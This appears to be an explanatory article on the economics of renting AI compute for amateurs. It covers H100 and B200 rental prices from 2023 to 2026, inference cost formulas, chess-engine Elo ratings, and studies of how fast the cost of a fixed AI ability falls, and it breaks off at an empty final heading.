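# Cheaper Rented Computing and Access to Frontier AI: What It Means for Amateurs

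## What does it mean to rent a strong AI system?

Renting a strong AI system means paying for temporary use of the computers that run it, or of the finished system itself. For example, a chess player might rent a fast server for an evening's analysis, or a programmer might pay a few cents to have a language model check some code. Most such systems run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best GPUs are expensive and awkward to house, but cloud companies own thousands of them and rent them to anyone with a payment card. They usually charge by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one GPU.

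Rental matters a great deal to amateurs because it gives them hardware they could never afford to buy. Amateurs here are people or small groups, however skilled, who work without the budget of a laboratory, a company or a state. Rental does not necessarily let them match frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given date, or people with enough money to run those models at full capacity.

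### Why a model that cost millions can cost cents to run

Compute is the amount of computation an AI system uses, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of hardware time. Some of it goes into training, when software adjusts the model's millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well or wins games against copies of itself. The rest goes into inference, which is running the finished model. Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often only part of a word.

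Training a language model takes far more computation than using it to answer a question. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives a rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Running the finished model takes about 2 × P operations per token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 5.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10^24 operations. A 1,000-token answer from that model takes about 6.4 × 10^13 operations, roughly 16 billion times fewer.

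The training cost $2.75 million. The team, at the Allen Institute for AI, used 1,024 H100s (a data-centre GPU from Nvidia) for about 56 days and priced them at $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes the earlier research needed to work out the training recipe. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the training cost of V3, a larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at $5.576 million.

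*AgBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents on personal devices, lists the price of using a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request in which the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs about a fifth of a cent.

A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has machines for. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. A customer pays for a small share of one copy's time. A developer that sells access may also have to recover some of the training cost through the price, but someone who rents a machine to run a model that was given away pays nothing towards its training.

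A model's running cost can still vary a lot, because developers can often make up for weaker training by having the model do more work on each question. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, gives an example. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, one model needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million, or 14 times as many.

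### Renting a machine, paying by the token, or subscribing

The most hands-on way to rent is to hire a bare machine and install the AI on it. This works only for software that its makers have released, such as the open-source chess program Stockfish or an open-weight language model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The renter decides nearly everything, including which version to run, how long it works on each problem and whether to retrain it on new material. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this access unrestricted, because a developer who has released the parameters can no longer charge for use or impose safeguards. A few developers release more than the parameters. The Olmo 3 team, for example, also published its training data, its code and intermediate versions of the model, so that outsiders can study or repeat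 the training. The renter also has to find a machine with enough memory, set everything up and fix what breaks.

An API (application programming interface) removes most of that work. The customer's program sends requests to a model on the provider's machines, and the provider bills by the token, usually at separate rates for input and output, as *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) explains. The customer decides what to ask, how often, and what to do with the answers, but the provider keeps the model and can refuse requests, raise the price or retire a version that customers rely on. Some APIs let customers partly retrain a private copy of the model, but as Pilz and colleagues note, users still reach the model only through the developer.

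A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee for a finished product such as a chatbot. Subscribers have the least control, because the provider chooses which models to offer, limits use and adds its own standing instructions. But they need no technical skill and know the bill in advance. Most of the strongest models are available only through an API or a subscription, because their developers keep the weights private.

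### On-demand, spot and contract rental

People who rent machines directly also have to decide how long to commit. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers the usual options, which are described in its *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*. With on-demand rental, the customer pays by the second and can stop at any time. With a contract, which AWS calls a reserved instance, the customer commits to a particular type of machine for one or three years and pays less.

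Spot rental gives customers spare machines at a discount of up to 90%, but AWS can take them back with two minutes' notice, according to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*. AWS sets the price, which its *Spot Instances* describes as adjusting gradually to long-term supply and demand. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* puts the historical average interruption rate at under 5%, but that average covers all regions and machine types, so it is weak evidence about the most sought-after GPUs at busy times.

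Whether the discount is worth it depends on the job. A training run that saves its progress every few minutes loses little if the machine becomes unavailable, but a live chess game may be lost. Chess players face this trade-off on a small scale in a marketplace where they rent each other's engines (programs that play or analyse a game) by the minute. *How does the Engine Cloud work?* (Wittmann, 2019) recommends paying a fixed rate when using a rented engine to play, so that nobody can outbid the player in the middle of a game.

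### What a task costs

An hourly rate does not tell a renter what a job will cost. The basic formula is:

cost of a task = (operations needed ÷ operations per hour actually achieved) × price per hour

Here is an example with invented numbers. A job requires a model with 50 billion parameters to process a million tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^17 operations. The renter pays $2 an hour for a GPU that could in theory do 4 × 10^18 operations an hour but in practice achieves 10^18, so the job takes a tenth of an hour and costs 20 cents. If the renter used the GPU badly and achieved only 5 × 10^16 operations an hour, the same job would take two hours and cost $4.

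Renters also pay for idle time. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a paper on companies adopting language models, calculates a firm's cost of running its own model as the number of GPUs times the hourly price times the length of the rental, however few tokens the firm processes. Someone who keeps the $2-an-hour GPU for a whole day to do six minutes of work pays $48.

Much of the gap between theoretical and achieved speed comes from memory. Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory, and it can share one fetch among many requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the simplest case, a single GPU handling short requests, like this:

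GPU-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × B) and (2 × N) ÷ C

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the memory delivers per second, C the operations the chip can do per second, and b the number of requests it handles together. The expression containing b is the time spent fetching parameters, and the other is the time spent on arithmetic. With one request at a time, fetching usually takes far longer, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Doubling the number of requests then halves the cost of each token, until b reaches pC ÷ 2B and the two times are equal. Spreading a model over many GPUs adds further time because the chips have to exchange data.

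*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that a server with four AMD accelerator cards produced about 89 tokens a second for a single request and about 1,327 a second in total for 64 simultaneous requests. At the API price of $0.28 per million output tokens, an hour of that output would cost about 9 cents with one request and about $1.34 with 64. Someone who sends one question at a time would have to rent the whole server for 9 cents an hour to match the API on output, while Ettinger and colleagues allowed $2 an hour for just one H100. API providers can fill their machines with many people's requests, but an amateur usually can't keep a machine that busy without a large job, such as thousands of documents it can process at the same time.

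Hardware that costs more per hour can also make a task cheaper. *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, from the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, compares the cost of running one model at the same speed per user on two kinds of Nvidia hardware. A million tokens cost $1.19 on H100s and $0.08 on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer GPUs. SemiAnalysis based these figures on what it costs a large company to own the hardware, so rental prices will differ. But the gap is almost 15 to 1, so a renter could pay several times more per hour for the newer chips and still save money.

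### Measuring what the money buys

To say whether a system is cheap, one also has to say how good it is. Games have an unusually clear measure, the Elo rating, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into a predicted score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A rating lead of 100 gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91, or ten points for every one the opponent scores.

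The formula can also convert a match score into a rating difference. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between Stockfish and AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72, a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Rating differences can be read this way only among players who have faced each other or shared opponents, so a program rated 3,200 on a list of programs is not necessarily 400 points better than a human rated 2,800 on a list of humans.

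Sellers of chess hardware often quote nodes per second instead, the number of positions an engine examines each second. This measure works well for comparing machines that run the same engine, but poorly for comparing different engines. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second in that match and AlphaZero about 80,000, yet AlphaZero won because its neural network picked out the moves worth examining.

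Chess also shows how much strength a user can add after training is over. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network for two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. The network was rated 1,658 when it chose moves without looking ahead and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which Braun estimates take under five seconds. These ratings come from Braun's own ladder of Stockfish opponents, but the gain of almost 1,600 points came entirely from extra compute during play.

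### Three prices that people confuse

When people say that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive, they may mean any of three prices. The first is the price of renting hardware, which cloud companies quote per GPU-hour. The second is the price of a fixed ability, meaning the lowest cost of reaching a set standard, such as 3,000 Elo or 70% on a particular exam. The third is the price of the best ability available, meaning what users pay for the best work of whichever system is leading at the time.

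The prices of a GPU hour, of work at a fixed standard, and of the best available work can move in different directions at once. Suppose the model that did the invented 20-cent job was the best of its day, and the GPU then doubles in price to $4 an hour. Meanwhile, someone releases a model that does the job just as well with a tenth of the operations, so the job now costs 4 cents, a fifth of the original price. A new leading model does the job better than either, but its long reasoning takes ten times the original operations, so the job costs $4, twenty times the original price.

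Pilz and colleagues describe two effects that follow when either price-performance (the amount of computation a dollar buys) or algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance) improves. The access effect is that more people can afford a fixed level of performance. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys higher performance, for the richest developers as well as for newcomers. Their analysis is about the cost of training, but the same distinction applies to running a model.

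According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), a chip shortage would make frontier AI more expensive, but ordinary users would not necessarily end up with weaker AI, because smaller, cheaper models would soon match the frontier of the day.

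## Is rented AI hardware getting cheaper?

Renting a given AI chip became much cheaper between 2023 and late 2025, then more expensive during 2026. The best-documented case is Nvidia's H100. One-year H100 contracts cost about $1.70 per GPU-hour when signed in October 2025 and about $2.35 when signed in March 2026. Newer chips cost far more per hour but can still be cheaper per unit of computing.

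### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis tracks the rental price of an H100 in two ways. Its composite index is a weighted average of hourly prices at many cloud companies and marketplaces, combined with survey data on contracts (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). Its price range for one-year contracts covers the middle half of the prices reported in a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The figures below are in dollars per GPU-hour.

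| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4.44 | 2.15–2.45 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | 2.10–2.70 |

Between late 2023 and October 2025, the composite price fell by 57% and the midpoint of the contract range fell by 43%. Amateurs rarely sign one-year contracts, so the 57% fall is probably closer to what they experienced. They also started out paying more, since the composite price in late 2023 was more than twice the contract price.

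Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the drop in rent. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $30,000 to buy in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. Competition probably explains most of the rest. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), cloud companies had plenty of spare GPUs in this period and cut prices to keep them in use before newer models arrived.

One-year contract prices for H100s rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, although most people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling. They thought H100s would lose value because Nvidia was starting to deliver its next generation of chips, Blackwell, which produce computing at a much lower cost. The composite index hardly moved, but on-demand H100s were sold out by February.

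Later figures come from other indexes, so they aren't an exact continuation of the same series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals at smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16, 2026, up 4.6% in 30 days. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the "implied" rental price of an H100 at $2.95 on November 28, up 2.1% in a week. The second article doesn't explain how the implied price was calculated, so the October figure is more reliable.

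### Why the price rose

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later, largely because its models are popular with programmers. Image and video generators added to the demand, as did companies running open-weight models on rented machines.

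Supply also grew more slowly than it might have. By early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory chip were on track to reach about four and five times their levels a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new installations. Large AI developers also renewed their H100 contracts, so those chips did not return to the market. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026.

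Some of the consequences directly affected small customers. A few of the largest specialist GPU clouds stopped renting out single servers, which usually hold eight GPUs. People who already had on-demand machines kept them running because they doubted they could get them back.

Higher prices did little to reduce demand. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost. If so, companies will keep renting at much higher prices. SemiAnalysis also helps to arrange GPU rentals and sells research to investors, so it has a stake in how valuable GPUs seem. But its basic point seems right, which is bad for amateurs. A hobbyist who rents a GPU to analyse chess games earns nothing from the results, and as prices rise will stop renting long before a software company does.

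The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) offers a more specific explanation, based on when leading models were released. He found that every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in the price of the B200, a Blackwell chip. This is fairly weak evidence, because developers release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance. Tunguz also accepts that supply interruptions matter.

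The shortage lasted into the autumn. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's September review of GPU clouds, that "GPU supply has gone to zero." Two months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh adds that new US limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia could free up more chips for American customers. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who thought some start-ups had committed to too much hardware.

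These reports are hard to reconcile with the November 28 prices, which rose over the week for the H100, the H200 (an H100 with more memory) and the B200. The B300, the newest and most expensive of the four chips covered, was the only one to get cheaper, falling 5.7%. The surplus may have begun with the newest chips, which AI developers rent in the largest quantities, and not yet reached the older ones. Forecasts don't help much to resolve the conflict. In April, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cited a Bank of America projection that demand would exceed supply through 2029.

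### New chips and old chips

The spring shortage affected the newest chips most. An index from the data company Ornn, which Tunguz cites, put the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 in late April, an increase of 114%. A B200 cost 28 cents an hour more than an H200 in November 2025 and $1.80 more by late April 2026.

Advertised prices show a split between generations over a longer period. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, followed the on-demand prices that cloud companies post on their websites and sorted the chips into three groups by age. These are the median prices per GPU-hour:

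| Group | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| Mostly 2020 to 2023, including the H100 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The 157% increase for the newest group is misleading, however. The group contains Nvidia's B200, B300 and RTX 5090, and AMD's MI300X, but at least some of these were not yet on sale in October 2024. The $2.12 price from that month may well be for the MI300X alone. If so, a renter who stayed with that chip paid 38% more in November 2026, when it cost $2.92, and the rest of the group's increase came from the arrival of expensive new chips.

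Prices for the oldest group have fallen because few people running modern language models want these chips, which have little memory and are slow by current standards. The middle group has held its value better than many accountants assumed. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models help keep older GPUs useful, because users can run these models on whatever hardware is cheapest for the job.

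Amateurs often don't need a data-centre chip. Sarı's November median prices were $0.48 an hour for the RTX 4090 and $0.72 for the RTX 5090, both of which Nvidia sells mainly to gamers. These cards have too little memory for the largest models, but they can run many smaller ones. The RTX 4090 was also easier to find, with 57% of listings marked as available, compared with 30% for the H100 and 15% for the B200.

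### Why price indexes disagree

In one week of October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Sarı's median for early November was higher still, at $3.92. Most of the difference between these figures comes from what each index counts.

An advertised price may attract few customers. A cloud company that charges $6 an hour and rents out almost nothing still counts as much towards the median advertised price as a busy competitor charging $2. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to larger transactions, so it is closer to the prices at which most of the business takes place.

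On-demand prices are also slow to change. According to SemiAnalysis, a cloud company usually keeps its on-demand price fixed as demand rises and falls, and raises it only once its machines are full and it expects them to stay full. A chart of advertised prices can therefore stay flat for months during a growing shortage and then jump. This explains much of the difference between the two columns in the first table during early 2026.

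Tunguz's claim that short-term prices move about 90 days before contract prices seems to contradict this. The two views may concern different things, since a spot price that changes daily can react much faster than a fixed on-demand price. But in this episode the H100's contract price was already rising in January and February, while the B200's short-term price was still $2.31 in early March. These are different chips, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter, but it gives little support to the 90-day rule.

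Prices also depend heavily on the size of the cloud company. Sarı found on-demand H200s for $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, and $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. According to a 2025 Financial Times report summarised by the market research firm TrendForce, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept their prices largely unchanged while smaller companies brought the average down. SemiAnalysis's composite gives extra weight to the large clouds, so it will tend to be higher than an index of small ones. An amateur willing to use a less familiar company can often pay well below the published average, although the cheaper machine may come with slower connections, less support or weaker security.

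Longer commitments also tend to cost less per hour. Sarı's median for a reserved H100 was $3.26 an hour, against $3.92 on demand. The gap was much wider for the B300, at $5.02 against $9.32. Very long contracts are cheaper still. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from company disclosures that a megawatt of AI data centre brings in about $40 million a year on commitments of three to six months, but between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Some of that gap may exist because companies signed the long contracts before prices rose. Even so, the largest buyers often pay much less for an hour of computing than someone who rents for a weekend.

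Spot prices are usually the cheapest option for people who can't commit. In November the typical spot discount was about 46% for the two newer groups of chips and 60% for the oldest. But the discount can disappear when a chip is scarce. During the spring shortage, SemiAnalysis reported customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot machines at Amazon, nearly three times the late April price of $4.95 on Ornn's index.

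### The price of a calculation

Price-performance, the amount of computation per dollar, accounts for improvements in chips that hourly prices leave out. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of newly sold AI chips improved by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, and the price of a single calculation falls by about a third each year.

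Epoch AI calculated a figure for each of the 12 quarters in this period, using sales and price estimates for 24 kinds of chip:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × number sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × number sold)

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for every kind of chip. Performance is the chip's maximum number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as higher performance. Epoch AI adjusted the prices for inflation and fitted a steady growth rate to the 12 results. The 90% confidence interval for that rate is 36% to 66% a year.

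Price-performance improved much less steadily than a single growth rate implies. It rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, when most buyers were still choosing H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on a GB300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, bought 2.33 times as much performance as one spent on an H100.

Renters may not have received the same improvement. Epoch AI used the prices that companies pay to buy chips, and a cloud company can keep the savings when demand is strong. Epoch AI also priced the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what they cost to make, so their price-performance looks better than it would at the price an outside customer would pay. The performance figures are theoretical maximums, and the data end in 2025, just before the sharpest increases in server prices and rents.

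The recent pace is faster than that of the previous decade. AI Impacts (2017), a research project on the future of AI, found that the price-performance of the best-value graphics chips was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or roughly 15% to 26% a year. It based this on theoretical speeds and launch prices. As a check, it used archived pages from PassMark, a website that tests hardware and lists its current price, which showed a tenfold improvement every 12 years and no sign of a slowdown between 2011 and early 2017.

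At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, a tenfold improvement would take just under six years. The difference between the two studies is only a rough guide to how much progress sped up, because they measured different things. AI Impacts looked at the cheapest sources of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI looked at the average dollar spent on AI chips, many of which have special circuits for the shorter numbers that AI models use. Epoch AI's recent rate is slower than the average over the previous quarter of a century, which AI Impacts put at a tenfold improvement every four years.

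AI Impacts estimated that in 2015 cloud computing cost about a hundred times as much per operation as other sources of computing. The price of one Amazon machine, on a three-year contract paid in advance, fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017, far too little to close the gap.

### Can a more expensive hour buy cheaper computing?

The H100 and the B200 make a good test. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 a maximum speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and the B200 about 2.25 × 10^15. Over an hour that comes to 3.56 × 10^18 operations for the H100 and 8.1 × 10^18 for the B200. Dividing the hourly price by these totals gives the cost of 10^18 operations:

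| Source of prices | H100 per hour | B200 per hour | H100 per 10^18 operations | B200 per 10^18 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarı, advertised, early November 2026 | $3.92 | $7.99 | $1.10 | $0.99 |
| EconoTimes, implied, November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | $9.52 | $0.83 | $1.18 |

The B200 is cheaper per operation than the H100 as long as its hourly price is less than about 2.3 times as high. In November 2026, it cost about twice as much per hour at the advertised prices, so each operation was 10% cheaper. At the implied prices, it cost more than three times as much per hour, and each operation cost 42% more.

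The B200 had a clearer advantage in the spring. Ornn's April figures imply a price of $3.15 for an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. At that price, 10^18 operations cost $0.88 on an H200, compared with $0.61 on a B200 at $4.95, even though the B200's price had just doubled.

Real jobs run below these maximum speeds. If both chips reach 40% of their maximum, every cost per operation in the table rises by a factor of 2.5 and the comparison stays the same. The ranking changes only when a job suits one chip better than the other. SemiAnalysis says that H100s can still offer the best value for training, while the largest language models run best on big systems such as the GB300 NVL72. This helps explain why that system's advantage per token, almost 15 to 1, is far larger than the GB300's advantage at maximum speed.

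Few amateurs can keep a system of that size busy. Someone who rents a machine directly to run a small model can compare costs most simply by timing a short sample of the job on two or three chips and multiplying each time by the chip's hourly price.

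## How fast does the cost of a given AI ability fall?

In 2024 and 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Chips improved much more slowly, so most of the fall came from models that needed less computation for the same work and from competition between the companies selling them. A fixed ability can therefore get cheaper even while GPU rents rise. The rate varies a lot between tasks and may have slowed in 2026. Meanwhile, running the best models has become more expensive.

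### How much cheaper the same score became

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2026) calculated the cost of running AI models on three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The tests were GPQA Diamond; SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real faults in software; and a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition. The team multiplied the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the price per token. The prices came from archived copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and tracks what they cost. Where several companies sold access to the same model, the team used the lowest price.

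If a model's price changed, the new price counted as a separate data point, so 93 models gave 138 data points for GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified had only 21. The team left out price rises that happened when cheap hosts dropped an old model, so prices may appear to fall slightly faster than they did for some customers.

They then fitted this equation to the results for each test:

ln(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

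The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 55%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes each year. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the cost each year is e^−1.67 ≈ 0.19 times the cost a year earlier, so the same score becomes 5.3 times cheaper each year.

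For their main results, Gundlach and colleagues removed every model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a well-informed customer would have no reason to choose it. The table shows how many times cheaper a fixed score became each year:

| Test | Best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
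| AIME practice problems | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | – | 1.6 |

The software result is weak because it rests on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. The slower rates for all models may reflect developers' other aims, such as faster answers or abilities that these tests don't measure. The first column of figures is more relevant to someone who is willing to keep switching to the best-value model.

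How fast the cost fell also depended on the score. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models into bands by their GPQA Diamond scores, the cost of reaching the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, and that of the lowest by only 1.7. One likely reason is that the first model to reach a new level is usually large and has few competitors, which leaves plenty of room for savings. Models at the lowest level were already small and cheap in 2024.

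### Where the savings came from

A model's price can fall because hardware gets cheaper, sellers accept lower profits, or algorithms become more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate these causes. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition keeps their prices close to their costs. The developer of a closed model may be able to charge a large markup until a rival appears, then cut the price even though the cost of running the model hasn't changed.

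If this is right, the price of open-weight models follows the cost of running them, and any faster fall in other prices comes from competition. That gives the following breakdown:

fall in price = hardware factor × competition factor × algorithmic factor

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing the open-weight results by 1.43 leaves an algorithmic factor of 3.2 for GPQA Diamond and 3.3 for AIME, hence their estimate of about 3 times a year. They calculated the competition factor by comparing closed models with open ones. A similar calculation from the table, using all best-value models instead of only closed ones, gives about 1.15 for GPQA Diamond and 2.5 for AIME. The combined factor for GPQA Diamond is then 1.43 × 1.15 × 3.2, or about 5.3.

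The algorithmic factor includes everything the other two leave out. For example, developers can use better training data or a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. They can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation.

### How reliable is the threefold estimate?

The weakest assumption is that open-weight prices follow costs. When a reader questioned it in a discussion of the team's earlier post, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, one of the researchers agreed that hosts may charge more for faster answers, and knew of no data that would resolve the question. Using the cheapest host reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If hosts cut their profit margins during the study, part of the threefold gain came from competition. Hosts may also have gained customers, which lets them process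 more requests together and lowers the cost of each token even without better algorithms.

The hardware factor is uncertain too. Epoch AI's more recent estimate that chip price-performance grows 49% a year would lower the algorithmic factor only slightly, to about 3.1. But many hosts rent their GPUs, and SemiAnalysis's composite price for an H100 fell by 36% between the third quarter of 2024 and October 2025. A host that rented H100s therefore saved a lot without changing chips. If it also moved to newer chips, its hardware costs probably fell by more than 30% a year, and the algorithmic factor would be lower than 3.

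The choice of models makes a bigger difference. With every open-weight model included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than the assumed improvement in hardware. The threefold gain therefore describes the best open-weight models and is little guide to a typical one. The method also matters. The earlier post, which used token prices, found that open-weight models became 3 to 4 times cheaper a year when it fitted one equation to all the models, and about 12 times cheaper when it sorted them into bands by ability.

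*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates algorithmic progress to study whether AI could speed up its own development. Tadepalli thought the threefold figure measured the right thing but came from too few open models over too short a period. The paper therefore gives it half the weight in an average and splits the other half between three estimates based on training. The result is about 2.5 times a year. Two of the training estimates are between 2.5 and 2.7 times a year, while the third, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is just 1.1. The rough agreement between running and training costs is encouraging, but they may not fall at the same speed.

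### Why a cheaper token can mean a dearer task

Most price comparisons use the price per million tokens, because providers publish it. What a user pays for a piece of work also depends on how many tokens the model needs:

cost of a task = price per token × number of tokens

Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, so the answer costs 1 cent. A newer model costs $1 per million, but it reasons at length before answering and writes 20,000 tokens, so its answer costs 2 cents. The task now costs twice as much, even though the price per token has fallen tenfold.

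The cost of a given ability can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting used about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was roughly a third of what it had been eight months earlier, which is equivalent to a fivefold drop per year.

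Token prices alone also don't reflect improvements in quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, and those for mid-range models every 1.55 years. These declines are much slower than 5 to 10 times a year, partly because a cheap model in 2026 can do far more than a cheap model in 2020.

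Gundlach and colleagues found in their earlier post that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. So someone who uses a model to search thousands of pages will have benefited more than someone who asks short questions that need long answers.

### Why Epoch AI found falls of up to 900 times a year

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. It set performance levels on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached each level. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher on GPQA Diamond for 12 cents per million tokens.

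Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are so much lower. They counted the tokens each model used, they started in April 2024 and so missed the unusually fast changes in the early market, and they had almost ten times as many models per test.

The number of tokens probably explains less of the gap than one might expect. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study because they produce far more tokens than other models. When it compared six of its price-per-token trends with the full cost of running the tests, the two fell at similar rates. They differed most in a case where the price per token fell by a factor of 400 a year and the cost of the test fell by a factor of 200.

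Small samples and short periods matter more. Epoch AI's study used 36 different prices in total, and it accepted trends based on as few as four. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond actually fell by a factor of about 62, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to 12 cents in December. But a line fitted through the four prices in those seven months and extended to a full year gives a fall by a factor of almost 900.

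The difference in periods is harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices fell unusually fast in the market's early years, but Epoch AI found that the fastest trends began after January 2024. When Epoch AI dropped the earlier data, its median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. So missing the early market can't fully explain the gap between the two estimates.

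Epoch AI has since become more cautious, estimating in February 2026 that the cost falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. It also described its 2025 study as poor evidence on this question, because the study excluded reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to developers training their models to do well on the tests. The figure of 900 is best treated as a brief, rapid fall in cost on one test.

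### Did the fall slow in 2026?

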